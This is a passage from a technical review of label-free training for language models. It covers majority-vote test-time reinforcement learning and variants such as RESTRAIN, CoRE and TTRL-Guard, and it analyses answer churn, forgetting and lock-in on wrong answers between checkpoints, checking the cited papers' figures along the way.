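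RESTRAIN also avoided TTRL's collapse after 50 steps, but only with the first change. Without it, the average fell to 37.5%, slightly below the untrained model. Raising the three-vote threshold to five or doubling the penalty also clearly lowered accuracy. Yu and colleagues compared these settings by benchmark accuracy, so finding good ones required an answer key even though the training did not.

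CoRE groups responses that give the same answer, then measures how similarly their reasoning is worded and how confident the model was while writing them, based on token probability. It can choose a less common answer if the responses that give it are similar enough and the model was confident enough in writing them.

Mehrish and Vascon calculate how much more similar the reasoning in the smaller group must be for its answer to win. If 24 responses share a wrong answer and eight share the right one, the reasoning in the eight must be (24 − 1)/(8 − 1), or about 3.3, times as similar. That is unlikely on its own, but the requirement falls if the model is more confident in its right responses. The difference in confidence they measured multiplies the requirement by about 0.29, lowering it to 0.95, so the right answer can win even if the reasoning in the eight is no more similar than in the 24.

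The method therefore depends on the model being more confident when it is right. Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors tend to have high token probabilities, so CoRE is least likely to help with these errors, which matter most here. Similarity or confidence alone did about as well as plain voting or worse.

CoRE's advantage over TTRL is small. Over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points and TTRL by 20.4. CoRE did better in 27 of them, worse in 13 and the same in two. Its results relative to TTRL ranged from 7.5 points better, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA, where TTRL had left the model below its starting accuracy, to 4.6 points worse, for Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark. CoRE was more accurate in 13 of the 14 comparisons on the two hardest levels of MATH-500, but in only one of seven on the full benchmark.

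Neither method can recover a right answer that never appears among the samples. RESTRAIN gives the most weight to questions with high agreement, including those where the samples agree on a wrong answer. The published experiments do not compare RESTRAIN, CoRE and tool verification with each other, and the average gains come from different models and training data.

### Choosing labels that fit together

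In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) look for a consistent set of labels across many questions instead of voting on each one. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives a set of labels a higher score when the model can predict each label from the other labelled examples, and a lower score when labels contradict each other, such as when two different answers to the same sum are both marked correct. It starts with a few random labels, then adds and changes labels in search of a higher score. They then train the model on the resulting labels.

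This method worked about as well as training on correct labels when the task was judging solutions to GSM8K problems or the truth of claims from TruthfulQA. It beat training on labels from paid human annotators when the task was judging which of two responses was more helpful. When Wen and colleagues tested it on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, its labels were no better than chance, because nothing about the poems made that preference stand out to the model.

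Correctness evidently stood out on the mathematics and TruthfulQA tasks. But the score measures only whether the labels fit together, so a consistent false belief could score just as well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues raised the same objection to searching for truth in a model's activations.

### What a curve of rising agreement reveals

A developer without an answer key can still plot the average reward during TTRL. This average measures how often the model's answers match its own majority answer, so it can rise whether or not the majority answers are right.

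The two training runs by Wilson and colleagues show that little can be learned about accuracy from the agreement curve. Both runs used the same questions in the same order, and agreement rose almost as fast in the run rewarded for matching the answer key as in the run rewarded for agreement. The curves alone gave little reason to expect the seven-point gap in accuracy between the models' majority votes on MATH-500.

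Agreement also became a worse estimate of accuracy during majority-vote training. It was 9 percentage points higher than accuracy at the start and 15 points higher at the end. In the run with the answer key, the difference stayed between 9 and 10 points. Both agreement and accuracy rose in the majority-vote run, but a growing share of the agreement was on wrong answers.

In the experiments with redrawn charts, agreement rose on the held-out chart types while accuracy fell. Those runs trained on 250 questions of five kinds, and on scatter plots the model's wrong answers were often the same. Wilson and colleagues' argument implies that averaging over a batch should not remove such shared errors. Agreement and accuracy are more likely to rise together when the questions are varied and the errors are scattered, but a developer can't confirm from the agreement curve that the errors are scattered,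 because the curve also rises as the model settles on a single wrong answer to a question.

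## Records of single questions: answers that flip between checkpoints

An agreement curve averages over all questions, so it doesn't show how the answer to any one question changes. A developer can see this without an answer key by saving checkpoints, asking each one the same questions and recording which answers change. Churn is the share of questions on which two versions of a model give different answers. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defined it for classifiers that engineers retrain whenever they have new data, because every update changed many predictions without improving them.

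### What churn proves without labels

Their example compares a classifier with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91%. If the successor keeps every right answer and corrects errors on another 1% of questions, churn is 1%. With the same accuracies, churn is 19% if the two models never err on the same question, because the answer changes on the 10% that the old model gets wrong and the 9% that the new one gets wrong.

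Churn between these two models must fall within that range. By the inequality that links disagreement between samples to their error rate, churn is at most the sum of the two error rates, here 10% + 9% = 19%. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove this for classifiers in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*.

The lower limit comes from sorting the changed answers into three groups. Let W be the share of questions that go from wrong to right, L the share that go from right to wrong, and N the share that go from one wrong answer to another. Then

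churn = W + L + N, and change in accuracy = W − L.

Accuracy therefore cannot rise or fall by more than the churn. If a developer has measured a checkpoint's accuracy on 1,000 labelled questions and a later checkpoint changes five of the answers, the later checkpoint's accuracy on the full set is within half a percentage point of the old figure, whatever the right answers are. If 200 answers change, the limit is 20 points, and the two checkpoints have an average error rate of at least 10%.

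Churn doesn't measure whether a model got better or worse. Swapping the old and new checkpoints turns every gain into a loss but leaves churn unchanged. Zero churn isn't evidence of accuracy either. Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out that a fully repeatable training procedure produces the same model every time, so churn is zero whatever the model's accuracy.

To find out whether a change is a gain or a loss, somebody has to label answers, but only ones that changed. In the best case of the 90/91 example, every changed answer is a gain, and ten labels are enough for statistical significance. In the worst case, a changed answer is a gain with a probability of only 10/19, and Cormier and colleagues estimate that the developer must label almost 1,000. Even 1,000 labels would detect the improvement only about half the time, because their test requires 527 gains and a probability of 10/19 gives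 526 on average.

### The noise level

Some answers change even when the developer changes nothing on purpose. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same kind of image classifier ten times on the same data and compared the runs.

| Image set | Accuracy | Churn between two runs | Churn on correctly classified images | Churn on misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
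| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |

Accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points from run to run, so gains and losses almost cancelled out. A developer who updated the ImageNet classifier and found 16% churn would have little reason to attribute it to the update. Wrong answers were also much less stable than right ones, as in the studies of rewording.

The runs differed in their random starting values and in the order of the training images. In a separate test with a smaller network on CIFAR-10, fixing both removed all churn on ordinary processors. On graphics processors, which do most AI training, 3.7% remained because their arithmetic is not exactly repeatable.

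Language models have the same problem. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates it with two copies of a model that differ only in the random seed used in further training. Both are 60% accurate, but their predictions match on only 20% of questions. This is the lowest possible overlap, because the two models' errors can't cover more than 80% of the questions, so it is a worst case rather than a typical value.

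Resampling also adds noise. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs at a temperature of zero, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. These figures are based on comparing whole texts, and differently worded texts can give the same answer. To measure noise in final answers, a developer can ask multiple-choice questions repeatedly, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) does with ten identical runs at each of three temperatures.

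Random variation between repeated answers can be larger than the effect of a new model version. *Ask Again* (2026) compares repeated lists of answers from commercial chatbots. ChatGPT's lists were slightly less similar when the reported model labels differed (0.929) than when they matched (0.953). Gemini's lists were slightly more similar when the labels differed (0.705) than when they matched (0.685), but they varied far more overall.

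**Subtracting the noise** takes two samples per question from each version. Let D₁ and D₂ be the rates at which the old and new versions disagree with themselves, and C the rate at which a sample from one disagrees with a sample from the other. The churn that resampling does not explain is

excess = C − (D₁ + D₂)/2.

For one question, the excess disagreement is how often the two versions' answers differ, minus the average of how often two answers from the same version differ. It equals half the sum of the squared differences between the versions' answer shares, so it is zero only if the shares are the same. Suppose training moves a model from 60% "Sydney" and 40% "Canberra" to 90% and 10%. Two answers differ 48% of the time if both come from the old version, 18% if both come from the new one, and 42% if one comes from each. The average of 0.48 and 0.18 is 0.33, so the excess is 0.42 − 0.33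 = 0.09. Subtracting only the old version's 0.48 would give −0.06, even though the answer shares changed.

This removes resampling noise but not retraining noise, which the developer can measure only by training more than once. A substitute that takes less compute is to train several about equally accurate models and see where they disagree. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) found that the cases where such models disagree often include most of the cases whose predictions change at the next update.

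### Right answers lost between versions

A negative flip is a question that the old version answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong. In the 90/91 example, this rate can be anything from zero to 10%. The paper tests signals that a developer could use to predict which questions will flip this way, and finds none that works universally.

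*MUSCLE* (2024) found many negative flips between released models, with rates reaching more than 60% in updates such as Llama 1 to Llama 2. Flips were more common where the new model was only slightly better. Some of these losses are minor, because the paper scored summaries on a continuous scale and counted even a small drop as a flip. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists the usual remedies, including training the new model to imitate the old one and combining the predictions of both. In self-training, imitating an earlier checkpoint would preserve its wrong answers along with its right ones.

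Counts of lost answers also include questions that the earlier checkpoint got right only by guessing. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) propose a correction for multiple-choice tests in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random.

1. Among guesses, there is one right answer for every k − 1 wrong ones. A model that gets 20% of four-option questions wrong has therefore guessed about 6.7% correctly.
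2. Multiply this share by the new version's error rate. If that is 30%, the result is 2%.
3. Subtract the result from the share of questions that went from right to wrong. If that share was 10%, 8% remains. (The paper prints "about 6%" for this example, which does not follow from its formula.)

The correction is probably too small because it uses the model's overall error rate as the chance that a lucky guess will be wrong the next time. A model that still doesn't know the answer will miss a four-option question three times out of four. If a model with 80% accuracy learned and forgot nothing, guessing again would change 5% of all its answers from right to wrong, but the formula would subtract only 1.3 percentage points. Harmon and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so some of what they count as forgetting is resampling noise.

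Even with these inflated counts, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting across almost 30 combinations of model and training method. The losses were concentrated in questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models generally lost less. Some losses did not reflect lost knowledge, because models specialised in programming sometimes answered a factual question and then wrote code, which made the answer hard for a program to extract.

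### Questions solved at one checkpoint and missed at the last

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, compared 13 reasoning models with the models they were built from, with random sampling turned off. Averaged over three benchmarks, each reasoning model lost between 6.1% and 16.0% of the questions, meaning that the original model got them right and the reasoning model got them wrong. OpenR1-Qwen-7B improved from 42.5% to 56.6% on a set of olympiad problems but lost 9.2% of them. It must therefore have gained 23.3%, so churn was at least 32.5%.

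They also trained models themselves and saved eight checkpoints from each run. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, trained by reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Right at the last checkpoint | Right at some checkpoint | Solved once, then missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 39.7% | 58.7% | 19.0% |
| MATH-500 | 73.8% | 89.6% | 15.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.8% | 74.7% | 40.9% |

The paper defines such figures as shares of all questions, although its abstract describes them as shares of the final errors. On MATH-500, the 15.8% of all questions amounts to 60% of the errors at the last checkpoint.

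The GPQA figure is poor evidence of forgetting, because a model that guessed independently at each of eight checkpoints would pick the right one of four options at least once on 90% of questions. Lucky guesses explain much less on mathematics problems, where the answer can be any number. To help rule out resampling noise, Li and colleagues also compared drawing all samples from the last checkpoint with drawing the same number from all eight. With 64 samples on AIME 2024, majority voting was right on about 13% of problems using the last checkpoint and 21% using all eight. The gain is only two or three problems out of 30, but voting across checkpoints also gained about seven percentage points on two other competition sets.

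### Following each question through TTRL

Those models learned from verified answers, whereas a model trained with test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) learns only from its own votes. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Hongxiang Lin and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Meituan tracked single questions through TTRL. They tested three models on four mathematics benchmarks and used the answer key only for analysis.

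For each question, they compared the average share of correct responses over the first three checkpoints with the average over the last five, then sorted the questions into six categories. The last two columns are for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500.

| Category | Right at the start | Right at the end | Share of questions | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | at least 70% | at least 60% | 2.8% | −4 |
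| Degraded | at least 50% | more than 20 points lower | 53.8% | −63 |
| Learned | below 15% | at least 50% | 0.2% | +76 |
| Marginal degraded | 15% to 70% | more than 15 points lower | 6.4% | −31 |
| Marginal stable | 15% to 70% | at most 15 points lower, or higher | 0.4% | −5 |
| Always wrong | below 15% | below 50% | 36.4% | 0 |

Across all three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, 21.6% of questions were degraded and 0.7% were learned. Lin and colleagues conclude that TTRL mostly sharpens answers the model already had and degrades far more questions than it teaches. But 269 of the roughly 343 degraded questions come from Llama on MATH-500. For Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark, only 0.8% of questions were degraded.

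The Llama result also seems inconsistent with the model's accuracy on MATH-500, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1% over the same training. The narrow definition of "learned" may explain this. A question that goes from 20% to 100% counts as "marginal stable", and one that goes from 10% to 45% counts as "always wrong", so many such gains could raise the average without adding any learned questions.

But the published figures rule this out. The marginal stable category is almost empty, and the always-wrong questions did not change on average. Multiplying each category's share by its average change and adding the results gives a fall of about 36 points. Even if every question ended as high as its category and average change allow, at most about 31% of the final responses would be right, far below the reported 52.1%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same calculation gives a fall of about nine points, while its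 reported accuracy rose by 3.8.

Therefore, either the per-question shares and the benchmark scores measure different things, or one of them is wrong. The main text defines the per-question measure as the share of responses that match the key, but the appendix describes it as the accuracy of the pseudo-label, which is the majority answer. The categories also overlap slightly, since a question that falls from 90% to 65% fits both "stable always right" and "degraded". The study is stronger evidence that wrong answers come to dominate on some questions than of how many questions are affected.

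### Why falling churn can be a warning

The study's most useful measure for monitoring is the flip rate, which is how often the majority answer to a question changes from one training step to the next. Calculating it requires no answer key. Lin and colleagues found that the flip rate rose early in training, while several answers were common, then fell sharply as one answer became dominant. Accuracy dropped visibly only afterwards.

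On MATH-500, the right answer appeared in 41.1% of Llama's samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after the flip rate had collapsed. Among the questions that ended as degraded or always wrong, the right answer won the vote in about 58% of early steps and in almost none by the last third of training. Lin and colleagues call the period in which the right answer can still win the vote the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window". It lasted about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the harder AIME problems.

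Churn between checkpoints can fall towards zero because training has finished successfully or because of lock-in, where the model has settled on one answer and further training doesn't change it. Suppose the majority answers about Australia's capital over 11 steps are Sydney, Canberra, Canberra, Sydney, Canberra, and then Sydney six times. The flip rate is 0.8 over the first five transitions and zero over the last five. If the two names are swapped throughout, the flip rates stay the same but the run ends on the right answer.

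A collapse therefore marks questions worth checking but doesn't show which ones the model got wrong. A developer could label a sample of the questions whose majority answer changed several times before settling, to measure how often the final answer was wrong.

The paper defines the match rate in two incompatible ways. In the introduction, it is the share of questions whose majority answer matches the answer key. In later sections, it is agreement, the share of responses that match the majority answer. Only agreement can be measured without an answer key, and the monitoring rules use it.

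Lin and colleagues describe lock-in on a wrong answer as irreversible once that answer has more than half of the votes. Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that this claim is too strong, since training on other questions corrected some wrong majority answers. But TTRL trains repeatedly on the same few questions, so a wrong answer's lead has many more chances to grow.

### TTRL-Guard

Lin and colleagues built TTRL-Guard, a version of TTRL with three changes. It tracks each question's flip rate and agreement over the last five steps.

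- **Smaller rewards for unstable questions.** The reward shrinks as the flip rate rises, and shrinks further if agreement is high at the same time. A question with a flip rate of 0.8 and agreement of 0.7 gets 42% of the normal reward.
- **Some reward for minority answers.** While the flip rate is above 0.3, any other answer with at least eight of 32 votes also earns a small reward. This keeps a right minority answer alive, but also any wrong one that is popular enough.
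- **Skipped updates.** If the majority answer used to change often and average agreement now exceeds 0.5, training skips the question 70% of the time. At most a quarter of all questions can drop out of a step this way.

The abstract says the rewards shrink as the flip rate declines, but in the formula they grow. Once a contested question has settled, its reward returns to full size, and if the answer is wrong, only the skipped updates still limit the damage. Skipping updates can also hold back training on a question that has settled on the right answer, because the rule doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

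The table gives accuracy averaged over the four benchmarks. Two competing methods are SCOPE, which weights votes by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps, and CoVerRL, which trains a model to check answers as well as write them.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | TTRL-Guard | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% | 29.6% (SCOPE) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% | 43.3% (CoVerRL) |
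| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% | 59.5% (SCOPE) |

TTRL-Guard beat plain TTRL on all three models, but added little to Qwen3-4B, which already answered 74.4% of the MATH-500 questions reliably at the start of training. The paper's headline 54% improvement on AIME 2025 is Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 15.6% to 24.1%, or two to three more problems out of 30. That benchmark accounts for about two thirds of the model's average gain, and the gains on the other three benchmarks were between one and two points.

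For Llama on MATH-500, TTRL-Guard cut the combined share of degraded and marginally degraded questions from 60.2% to 28.0%, and accuracy rose from 52.1% to 57.3%. SCOPE reached 61.7% accuracy. Lin and colleagues also treat timing as causal evidence, because their methods lowered the flip rate before their accuracy pulled ahead. But on AMC, one of the two benchmarks they use to show this, the final scores of TTRL and TTRL-Guard differ by only 1.4 points, or about one problem.

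According to its paper, TTRL-Guard should work best when a model's initial accuracy is between about 30% and 70%. A weaker model may produce no correct minority answer to protect, and a stronger one has few questions at risk. The settings also need tuning for each set of questions. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, changing the flip-rate threshold moved accuracy by up to 2.5 points, while the whole method gained only one point over plain TTRL. Finding the best setting requires an answer key, as it does for RESTRAIN.
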